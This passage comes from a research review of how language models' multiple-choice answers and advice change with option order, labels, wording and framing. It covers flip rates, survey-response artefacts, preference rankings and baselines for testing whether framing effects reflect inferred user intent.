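| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
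| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In the study's worst case, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The model was given five worked examples and answered directly.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected. This is broadly true, but when answering directly in English, Qwen3-235B had a larger range than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger range than DeepSeek-V3.2. In English, written reasoning made a more consistent difference than model size. This fits Ok and Lee's account, since a model writes its reasoning after the whole list and can draw on every option. In their experiments, a prompt to think step by step roughly halved the performance drop from putting the passage last.

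English results do not reliably predict results in other languages, even when models write out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B's range was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The other languages had only 1,425 questions each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

The study also describes models with a built-in reasoning mode as nearly immune to position, but it tested that mode only in the two DeepSeek models. The mode reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepSeek-V4 showed little effect even without it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) adds support from outside that family. Shuffling the options of a law school admission test had no meaningful effect on accuracy in eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But the best of them scored 97 to 99 per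 cent with the original order, which leaves little room for any effect.

Prompted reasoning is less reliable. With five worked examples in English, GPT-5.2's range was 2.2 points when it answered directly and 8.1 when the examples included reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning strengthened or reversed the preference for a position in four small models making economic choices.

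As with layout, the flip rate can be high even when accuracy is stable, because the accuracy range is only a lower limit on the share of questions whose answers flip.

Ok and colleagues measured flips directly in three OpenAI models of 2026, using 535 MMLU questions and one-letter replies. Unlike most studies, theirs also repeated one of the orders to see how often the answer changed with no reordering at all:

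| Model | Answers that changed on repetition | Answers that changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For two of the models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the same question did. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear additional effect, of about 4 points.

Huang and colleagues found a clearer order effect in GPT-6 Luna when they used it to make quick decisions without written reasoning. The model gave identical answers to identical requests in their tests, perhaps because they collected its answers differently, so random variation between runs could not explain any changes in its answers. Shuffling the options changed an average of 13.2 per cent of its answers across five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it changed 27.7 per cent.

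## Choices that have no correct answer

If a model's answer to a quiz question flips, at least one of its two replies was wrong. This need not be true when the question is which job to take or which joke is funnier. Both replies might be acceptable, especially if the model doesn't rank every pair of options. A researcher can still calculate a flip rate, but it is harder to interpret. If only the order of the options changed, neither reply alone is reliable evidence of what the model prefers.

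### Surveys given to language models

Researchers often give models opinion surveys and compare the replies with those of human groups. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined this practice with 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. These models are old, and many were not trained to follow instructions. They were asked 25 questions from a US census survey, such as what a person's sex was or whether the person had given birth in the past year. The researchers read the models' answers from the first-token probabilities of the option letters.

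The person in the question doesn't exist, so no single reply is correct. How evenly a model spread its probability depended much more on the model than on the question. A model that had learned about the US population might be expected to split its probability about evenly on sex and put most of it on "no" for the question about giving birth, but these models did not.

To find out why, the researchers rearranged the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) while keeping the letters in place. A model with no preference for a letter or position would then choose each letter equally often on average. All the models deviated substantially from this, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer favored A especially strongly. Instruction training made little difference. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex changed GPT-2's imaginary population from mostly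 male to mostly female.

In a follow-up with some of the open models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions separately. Both affected the answers, but letter preference was more common and persisted in larger models. The researchers suspected that the models favored "A" because English sentences often begin with that word. When they replaced B with I, which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to favoring I. With letters such as R, S and N, which are about equally common, letter preference weakened somewhat but position preference grew. It is hard to see these preferences as inferences about the user, because labeling an answer "I" doesn't hint that the user wants it chosen.

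Averaging a model's answers over all the orders removes the effect of the letters and positions. After this adjustment, the models without instruction training gave almost exactly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. The content of the answers therefore had almost no influence on their choices. This result isn't evidence of balanced views, because a model that always picks A would get it too. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's adjusted answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

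This matters for claims about whose opinions a model shares. An earlier study of opinion polls found that models without instruction training most resembled people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, of the income, political and religious groups polled, these gave answers closest to an even split.

### Noise in measures of cultural values

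Some more recent models also give unstable answers to surveys of cultural values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, build on a test of five leading models by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), *Randomness, Not Representation*, which found such evaluations unreliable, partly because the answers were unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to separate random variation between runs from the effect of the prompt. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey, with 30 different sets of opening instructions and ten repeated runs of one of them. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

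$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers across repeated runs, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the models' average answers differ. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different rating from the original prompt. But the standard deviation was only 1.23 points, so most of the changes were probably small.

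These results cannot serve as an information-free baseline because the prompts kept the question the same but varied the tone, from friendly to combative, and the identity the model was supposed to adopt, such as "an average human being" or a world citizen. A world citizen might well answer questions about national pride differently from an average human being.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that a model lacks a settled view, because the ratio measures whether the survey can distinguish between models. If all 12 models rated something between 6.9 and 7.1 on average, and each varied by half a point, the ratio would be far above 1 because the models agree, even though each is fairly consistent.

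### Two identical portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a simpler test. It offered 12 models a choice between two investment portfolios, A and B, with the same expected return and the same risk. The models had to reply immediately with one letter. According to the principle of label invariance, an option's value should not depend on its label, so each letter should get half of the probability. The study treats this as an axiom of rational choice, which it calls reflexivity, and scores it as follows:

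$$R = 1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same letter. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means one letter received more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. They included GPT-4o (0.009) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.000). Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.836) and Gemma 2 9B (0.797) came close to satisfying the axiom.

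Llama 3.1 8B's high score partly reflects how weak its preferences were in general, since a model that barely distinguishes between different portfolios can more easily treat identical ones alike. An extra percentage point of expected return changed its log odds by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.000.

Choosing A every time does no harm when A and B are the same, and it doesn't show that the models had no preferences between options that differ. After the study corrected for the effect of the labels, all 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects.

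### Always picking A as a sign of indifference

When a model picks A regardless of which option is labeled A, its choice has at least three possible interpretations. The model may have no preference about the content, be indifferent between these particular options, or have several competing rankings.

Many small models appear to have no preference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in features such as price, floor and view. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, consistently chose the first room, whatever it offered. A model that answers this way can still have a faint preference that its replies don't show. In the portfolio study, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities followed return and risk quite closely once the researchers removed the effect of the labels.

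Larger models do respond to content. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Order effects were rarer in larger models, but when they showed no clear preference, GPT-4o still tended to pick option A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick option B.

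Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose between two options expresses indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. In their example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. The amount evidently affected its choice, and $3,000 seems to have been close to the value it placed on the car.

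Their other evidence comes from predicting a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value and an amount of random variation, fitted these to some of the choices, and predicted the rest. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, markedly improved predictions for a wide range of models.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the ranking of outcomes by averaged value also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, or replaced A and B with other labels. But a model can still flip many of its choices between closely matched outcomes while this ranking stays stable.

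### The same pattern from a fixed lean

GPT-4o's choices about the car don't require a signal of indifference. They could also come from a constant lean towards A that decides the matter whenever the options are nearly tied. Let $u$ be the strength of the model's preference for the money over the car, and $b$ its lean towards A, both measured in log odds. Then:

$$P(\text{money at A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+b)}} \qquad P(\text{money at B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-b)}}$$

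These are the probabilities that the model chooses the money when it is beside A and when it is beside B. Suppose that $b$ is 3 for every question:

| Offer | $u$ | Takes money when it is at A | Takes money when it is at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −6 | 4.7% | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| $3,000 | 0.5 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% |
| $10,000 | 6 | 99.99% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

This imaginary model behaves just like GPT-4o, but at $3,000 it slightly prefers the money instead of being indifferent. Without the lean, it would take the money 62 per cent of the time.

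Averaging the two orders would improve the predictions here too, because when $u$ is 0, the average is exactly 50 per cent for any value of $b$, whatever causes the lean. The improvement Mazeika and colleagues found is good evidence that models have preferences underneath their order effects, but it cannot show whether models answer "A" to express indifference or just by default.

Several other findings fit a default better than an expression of indifference. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offered the letters A and I, A was still available, so a small model that used it to express indifference would have had no reason to switch. Models also lean towards certain labels and positions on factual questions when they rate their top two answers almost equally likely. In that case a model choosing between Venus and Mercury is unsure which is right, rather than indifferent to which it picks.

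In the hotel study, the fitted coefficients of Reusens and colleagues imply that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured the first room as if it were about HK$960 a night cheaper, when rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was about HK$100. A lean as strong as Llama's would lead a travel assistant to pick the first room even when the second was clearly better value, not only when the two were tied. However, this calculation assumes that the lean is equally strong for every pair of rooms, so it can't show whether the lean is limited to near-ties.

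*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* states that the label affected choices only when the portfolios were exactly the same, which is some evidence that the label effect signals indifference. But elsewhere the paper describes the same bias among nearly identical options, and its estimates correct for a constant bias in every comparison.

Researchers could settle this by measuring the lean separately for each pair of options. Let $L_1$ be the log odds of A over B in one order and $L_2$ the log odds of A over B after the options swap places. Then:

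$$b = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} \qquad u = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

If the default were fixed, $b$ would be about the same at $10,000 as at $3,000. If "A" expressed indifference, $b$ would be large near a tie and shrink as the preference grew stronger. The portfolio study recorded seven open models' scores for both letters in both orders, so it already has the data needed to test this. It used the half-difference to estimate preferences, and the half-sum could be used to distinguish these two cases.

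Changing the amount of money in small steps would also help. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,500 to the car. If a model answered A in both orders at every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, it could not be indifferent at all of them, since it presumably prefers more money to less. It would have either a default that overrides mild preferences or a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' example has only three amounts, so it doesn't show how wide the range of such answers is.

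Another test would add a "no preference" option. If the model had been answering "A" to express indifference, it should switch to the new option, but if "A" was only a default, many of its answers would stay there. The new option's own label and position could also influence the answers, so researchers would have to rotate it through the list.

If a model defaults to "A" only when it is indifferent between the options, a user loses nothing by following its advice. But a default can also override a slight preference for the other option, and users can't detect this because they normally see only one order.

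### Several rankings in one model

A model could also have several rankings, each consistent, and use different ones in different replies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open models. Each model compared every pair of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The models saw each pair many times, in both orders, with four versions of the instructions and random letters as labels.

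Suppose that a model has a single ranking and that its choices vary only because of independent noise, with the same distribution for every item. If it chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half of the time, its choices must then satisfy:

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\ p_{jk})$$

where $p_{ik}$ is how often it chooses $i$ over $k$. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule when it had to decide whom the car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than a single ranking with this kind of noise could explain. They remained when the researchers looked at one version of the instructions and one presentation order at a time.

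Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each reply follows one of up to five rankings. In most cases, it predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the isotopes. For the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. City populations are facts, so this looks like confusion about Denver.

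The case against a single ranking is also weaker than it seems, because the rule above assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to vary more than others. For example, option X might have a slightly higher average value than Y and Z but fluctuate wildly, while Y and Z are steady and Y is a little better than Z. The model would then choose Y over Z almost always, but X over Z only slightly more than half of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. Uneven noise still could not produce a full circle like the one with the athlete under Mazeika and colleagues' assumptions, but they found such circles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models in their study.

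Order effects may also have contributed to the violations. When Chawla and colleagues held the presentation order fixed, the item that came earlier in their dataset always appeared first (or, in the other condition, always second). A bias towards the first option can then produce circular preferences by itself. Suppose three items, in dataset order, have values of 0, 2 and 4, and the model picks the first option unless the second is better by more than 3. It will choose the first item over the second, and the second over the third, but the third over the first. The pooled data avoid this problem because they balance the two orders, but they mix different versions of the instructions. So neither analysis rules out both order effects and effects of the instructions.

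The labels are another possible cause. According to the paper's pseudocode, the program drew two random letters for each pair of items and kept them through all the repetitions, so a model that favored one letter would have favored the same item every time. The researchers mention that the labels could be checked separately, but they concentrated on instructions and order.

Even if models have several rankings, that alone doesn't explain order effects. In Chawla and colleagues' statistical model, which ranking a reply follows is random, so answers would vary just as much if the options stayed in the same order. Reordering the options would matter only if it changed how likely each ranking was. Fitting the rankings separately to the data from each order would show whether it does.

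## How a meaningless change can test an intent explanation

A model that changes its advice when a user writes "die" instead of "live" may have inferred something about what the user wants. It can hardly have inferred anything from a double bar between the options. If the double bar changes the advice nearly as often, inference is probably not the main cause of the change after "die" either. In full, the argument runs:

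1. A new separator or a random reordering carries no information about the user's intent.
2. A model that answered only by inferring intent would therefore keep its answer after such a change.
3. Real models sometimes switch, so something besides inference about intent affects their answers.
4. The same thing is at work when the framing changes. A framing effect therefore supports the intent explanation only if it exceeds the baseline, or goes in the direction that the inferred intent predicts.

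### Telling the model that the order is random

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) suggests that on questions of opinion, models may use the wording, labels or order of the options as evidence about how to respond. If so, a model might treat even a random order as a clue, and telling it that the order is random should shrink the order effect.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran this test on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model had to choose which of two items, such as countries, was closer to a third. Some prompts ended with a statement that the user had randomized the order and labels, some with a statement that the user had chosen them, and the rest with neither. If GPT-4 had treated the order as a clue, its preference for the first option should have weakened after "randomized"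 and perhaps grown after "chosen". Across about 64,000 answers, it picked the first option 63.8 per cent of the time after "randomized" and 65.0 per cent after "chosen". Its preference for the label B over C hardly changed either.

Llama 3.1 did react to both statements, which made it favor the second option instead of the first. Since the statements give opposite accounts of where the order came from, the model was probably responding to the presence of an extra sentence and not inferring anything from its meaning.

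*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites this study and the one by Zheng and colleagues for the claim that disclosure fails to remove the bias. Both sources support the claim, but the figure it quotes, GPT-4 choosing one option up to 91.67 per cent of the time, comes from a different experiment by Brucks and Toubia, in which no prompt mentioned randomization. Zheng and colleagues tested disclosure only on GPT-3.5, and their instruction also told the model to consider the options fairly. So the evidence covers three models, all now old.

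A failed disclosure means little unless disclosure can remove an inference when a model is making one. Gui and Toubia provide some evidence that it can. In their simulated grocery store, models had been inferring other prices from the one they saw. Telling them that the price was random reduced the error in their predictions of human purchases by 1 to over 60 per cent, depending on the model, and also helped reasoning models. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do, which may account for some of the gain.

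The same test would work for framing. A prompt could state that a coin toss decided whether to describe the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. If that reduced the framing effect while a similar statement left the order effect unchanged, the intent explanation would be well supported. If the framing effect survived, the result would be harder to interpret, since the effect could still come from an inference made out of habit.

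### Answers that are nearly tied

Even an ideal reader of intent could change its answer after a trivial edit if two answers were almost equally good. Suppose a model is 50.5 per cent confident that the user would prefer the certain programme. The odds are about 1.02 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio just above 1.02 in the other direction would reverse its advice. A separator could conceivably carry that much information. At an exact tie, the model needs no evidence to switch, and always choosing the first option would work as well as any other rule.

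This excuse weakens quickly as confidence rises. At 90 per cent confidence, only a ratio above 9 would justify a switch, and at 99.9 per cent it would have to exceed 999. Yet in the shuffling test by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B changed 7 per cent of the answers for which its measured certainty was at least 0.999. If that measure is right, near-ties cannot explain those changes. However, the test measured certainty by asking about each option alone, and a model may be more certain of an option in isolation than alongside the others.

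Forced choices make the problem worse because they turn weak leanings into definite answers. *Randomness, Not Representation*, by Khan and colleagues, repeated a comparison of countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used to study models' values. The countries received fairly uniform scores when the scale included a neutral answer, but a hierarchy appeared when it didn't. A framing study could offer a neutral answer and count how many flips remain.

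Near-ties inflate both the baseline and the framing effect, so a researcher can still compare the two by measuring both on the same questions. Measuring probabilities as well as flips also helps. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a flip rate misses real changes such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. That fall is a shift of 1.2 in log odds, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip but is a shift of only 0.08. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate how far each edit moves the probabilities on each question, and test whether the edit of interest moves them further on average than the baseline edit.

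### Choosing a fair comparison

A baseline measures sensitivity to the prompt only if it exceeds the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three models changed their decisions on reworded clinical cases less than 9 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent on identical prompts. The argument from meaningless changes is weak for such models, because a framing effect well above the repetition rate would have to come from the new wording.

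A model that ignored the prompt altogether would give equally stable answers to reworded cases. To guard against this, the clinical study also made a change that ought to matter, reversing which treatment the patient preferred. The models' decisions changed sharply only after this reversal, so their stable answers to the reworded cases were not a sign that they had ignored the patient's values.

Another difficulty is that the edits being compared can differ in size. Recasting a decision from lives saved to deaths may replace a dozen words, whereas a new separator changes a few characters. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, which changes both the thing of interest and the text that carries it. To separate the two, they measure the share of tokens that the edit changes and have a language model paraphrase the original prompt so that about the same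 share changes. If none of 50 attempts comes within half a percentage point of that share, they use the closest paraphrase that changes fewer tokens than the edit did. This avoids a baseline that is too strong, but one that is too weak could make an ordinary edit look special.

Such a baseline can change the conclusion. Swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 per cent. Without the second figure, the first would look like sensitivity to gender.

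A paraphrase matches a framing edit in size but may carry information of its own. Changing a separator avoids that problem but is a smaller edit, though a researcher could make it larger by changing every separator and label in the prompt. Because the two baselines have different weaknesses, a careful study would use both.

Counting tokens does not guarantee a fair match either. Kamal and colleagues changed factual and opinion questions in several ways and measured consistency, the average share of versions that received a question's most common answer. Consistency was 0.913 for paraphrases, 0.808 for changes of format and 0.407 for changes of order. Rewording an instruction affected the models' answers less than rearranging its layout, although most people would call rewording the bigger change. Changes of order were the most disruptive even for factual questions, where they gave a consistency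 of 0.485.

If different changes cause such different amounts of noise, the noise from one may not predict the noise from another. A baseline measured by shuffling options could be high enough to hide a real response to framing, while a baseline measured with small spelling mistakes, where consistency was 0.927, could be low enough to make ordinary noise look like inference.

Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether these changes share a mechanism. *PSF-Med* (2026) suppressed one internal feature in a medical model that reads images and text. Flips fell by 38 per cent for paraphrases close to a negation but by only 19 per cent for swaps of individual words, which suggests partly different causes.

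Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, reach a different conclusion using activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another to test whether the first answer returns. They rewrote political statements in several ways and found that copying activity in the middle and later layers restored the original answer for every type of rewrite. They infer that the different types of rewrite affect the output through a largely shared mechanism.

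But some of the rewrites reversed the statement's meaning, so the shared route carries appropriate responses to meaning as well as noise. Copying activity late in the computation also overwrites most of what the model has computed by then, regardless of where the change began. Sharing the last part of the route is therefore weak evidence that two changes in the model's answer have the same cause.

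The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a framing change brings the same noise as a meaningless change. If a framing effect is larger than the effects of several different meaningless changes, that is reasonable evidence of something beyond general sensitivity to prompt changes. A framing effect no larger than the effect of answer order is weak evidence against the intent explanation.

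### The arithmetic of flips

Suppose that a model chooses between two options on 1,000 questions. A meaningless change flips 20 per cent of its answers and a change of framing flips 40 per cent. It's tempting to subtract and credit the framing with 20 per cent. But the framing edit brings noise with it, and when both the noise and the framing flip the same answer, the answer ends up where it started. Let $b$ be the chance that noise flips an answer and $f$ the chance that the framing itself does. If the two are independent, the observed rate $o$ counts the answers that exactly one of them flips:

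$$o = b(1-f) + f(1-b)$$

Solving for $f$ gives:

$$f = \frac{o-b}{1-2b} = \frac{0.40-0.20}{1-0.40} = 0.33$$

The 0.40 in the denominator is twice the baseline and matches the observed rate only by coincidence. In this example, the framing flips about 333 answers and noise flips 200. About 67 answers flip twice and return to their original values. That leaves 267 answers changed by the framing alone and 133 by noise alone, or 400 in all.

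The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the framing and the noise flip answers independently. If the framing flipped only answers that the noise had not flipped, subtraction would give the correct figure, 20 per cent. Suppose instead that the noise affects only 400 near-ties and flips half of them. About half of those answers will change whatever the framing does, so these 200 flips cannot be used to measure its effect. The other 200 observed flips must come from the 600 settled questions. The framing would then flip a third of the settled answers and anything from none to all of the near-ties, which is between 20 and 60 per cent overall. Researchers can narrow this range by estimating the baseline separately for close and settled questions.

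A flip rate also ignores direction. Here are two ways to get 400 flips in 1,000 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble:

| | Certain to gamble | Gamble to certain | Flip rate | Net shift to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered flips | 200 | 200 | 40% | 0 points |
| Directed flips | 350 | 50 | 40% | 30 points |

Both rows exceed a 20 per cent baseline by the same amount, but only the directed flips look like a response to something the user might want. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 400 flips would split 200 to 200, give or take about 10, and a 350 to 50 split would practically never happen.

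Large numbers of flips often cancel. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a test in which rewording the English answer options turned 102 wrong answers right and 149 right answers wrong. These 251 changes produced a net loss of 47 correct answers, or 1.9 points.

Yang and colleagues test for direction by coding one version of an edit as +1 and its opposite as −1, then estimating how far the output moves with the code. The researcher has to make the prediction before seeing the result, because afterward they can usually think of an intent that fits it. They also have to rotate the order of the options. If the guaranteed outcome always came first and the new wording made the model favor the first option more, the shift would look like caution.

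### Variation across intents, wordings and runs

A flip rate compares two versions of a prompt at a time. The method of Kunievsky and Evans handles many at once by dividing the total variance of a model's numerical answers into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_I(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I])}_{\text{intents}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I[\operatorname{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])]}_{\text{wordings of one intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{repeated runs}}$$

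Here $v$ is the answer, $I$ the intent and $p$ the prompt. Suppose a model estimates the length of two journeys, with two wordings of each question. Its average answers are 40 and 44 minutes for the shorter journey and 58 and 62 for the longer one, and the variance between repeated runs is 15. The journeys' averages, 42 and 60, each lie 9 minutes from the overall average of 51, so intent contributes 81 to the variance. The average for each wording lies 2 minutes from its journey's average, so wording contributes 4. The total variance is 100, so intent accounts for 81 per cent of it, wording for 4 per cent and repeated runs for 15 per cent.

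Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as transport and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents, each worded in 10 ways. They made the wordings by translating prompts through a chain of languages and back into English, then collected 25 answers to every prompt from each of five models. Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in answers from the two smallest Llama models and about 50 per cent in answers from the three larger models.

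The small models also had low wording shares, but most of the variance in their answers came from repeated runs, so neither the intent nor the wording made much difference. The larger models responded more to both. A small response to wording is therefore not enough to show that a model has grasped what the user wants.

The intents in this experiment differed in explicit details, such as the income in a tax question, so a model could get a high intent share by using the facts in the prompt, without inferring any unstated wish. To study framing, a researcher would need to treat gain and loss descriptions as one source of variation and separators as another, and compare their shares.

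Huang, Padó and Weeber applied the same division to their political statements, which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Gemma-3-4B's ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between two grammatical forms of the same statement, by 2.1 to 2.3 points between two different statements, and by at most about 0.4 points between two runs of one prompt.

The wording share in such results may not all be noise. In all four models, ratings moved most after rewrites that highlight part of a sentence, such as "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers…". They moved least when a verb such as "request" became "make a request", which adds no emphasis. Speakers usually emphasize things for a reason, so the models may have picked up a real cue, although the highlighting rewrites also rearranged more of the sentence. The decomposition measures how much wording affects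 the ratings but can't show whether that effect is justified.

### Looking for inferred intent inside the model

If a framing effect comes from an inference about the user, the model's internal activity should contain some trace of that inference. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used probes to look for such traces. In each message, a user shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The last part of the message was the same in both cases, and only the lead-in revealed which the user wanted. Kwon trained each probe on seven phrasings of the lead-in and tested it on an eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, the best probe was right every time, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance.

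Kwon then removed the explicit request. In one lead-in, the user mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother; in another, that it was going into a portfolio. Probes identified the implied wish in 87 to 95 per cent of cases across six models. The classifier given only the words reached 65 per cent, so vocabulary partly revealed the wish. Warmth could also have revealed it, since the birthday lead-in was warmer than the portfolio one. Probes trained on warm messages still worked on neutral ones, but less accurately, at 63 to 83 per cent.

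A model can represent what a user wants without acting on it. Qwen2.5-3B gave unrequested feedback to about a third of users who had asked only for recognition. When Kwon added an intent-related direction to the model's activations, the share of suitable replies rose from 65 to 98 per cent. At that strength, the intervention could also override an explicit request for criticism, so it did more than correct the mistake.

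These results make the intent explanation more plausible, because they suggest that even small models form some representation of what a user wants. But they do not test framing, because a birthday present and a portfolio piece are different facts, not two descriptions of the same fact, like 200 survivors and 400 deaths out of 600. A closer test would train a probe on users who openly ask for caution or boldness, then apply it to the two versions of the disease problem. The intent explanation predicts that the probe's output will change with the framing but not with the separators. It also predicts that blocking the direction found by the probe will reduce the framing effect. Without that second result, the model could represent the inferred intent without using it to answer.

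### Bias can exceed the baseline too

A model's response to a change can be larger than every baseline and go in a predictable direction without being an inference about the user. Yang and colleagues asked a model to identify people's occupations from short biographies and found that changing the gender in a biography shifted the answers systematically. The shift was clearly distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing. It reflected gender bias, not a difference in intent, because the user wanted to know the person's occupation in both versions. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a test of whether a model is especially sensitive to something, not whether it should be sensitive to it.

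Framing effects can be explained in the same two ways. In *Framing Matters* (2026), telling a story in value-laden terms flipped models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The models may have inferred the narrator's values and tried to respect them, or the loaded words may have swayed them regardless of what the narrator wanted. The direction of the change does not always show which explanation is right, because a learned association between loss words and gambles could shift advice the same way as a guess about the user's wishes.

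One way to test the intent explanation is to state the user's goal, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. The user could say in the prompt that they want to rule out any chance that everyone dies, and then describe the programmes in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Only the certain programme meets that requirement. If framing affects the model's advice by hinting at what the user wants, the model should now recommend the certain programme both times. If the word "die" still moved its advice towards the gamble, inference about intent would be a poor explanation.

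## Studies that compare framing effects with a baseline

Six studies from 2026 compare the effect of framing with the effect of repeated runs of the same prompt, neutral text, paraphrases, or a different order. None of them uses the cleanest baseline, a prompt that differs only in its separators or brackets. How much each result shows about framing depends on which other sources of change its baseline leaves out.

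### Repeating the same prompt

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* uses the simplest baseline. Its prompts describe someone considering a risky step, such as investing $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version might give a 60 per cent chance that the step will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version a 40 per cent chance that it will not. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The test used 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with four different chances of success.

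Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 per cent of 6,644 comparisons. The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and between 22 and 33 per cent for the other six models. Almost all the changes were to or from "uncertain". Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6 per cent.

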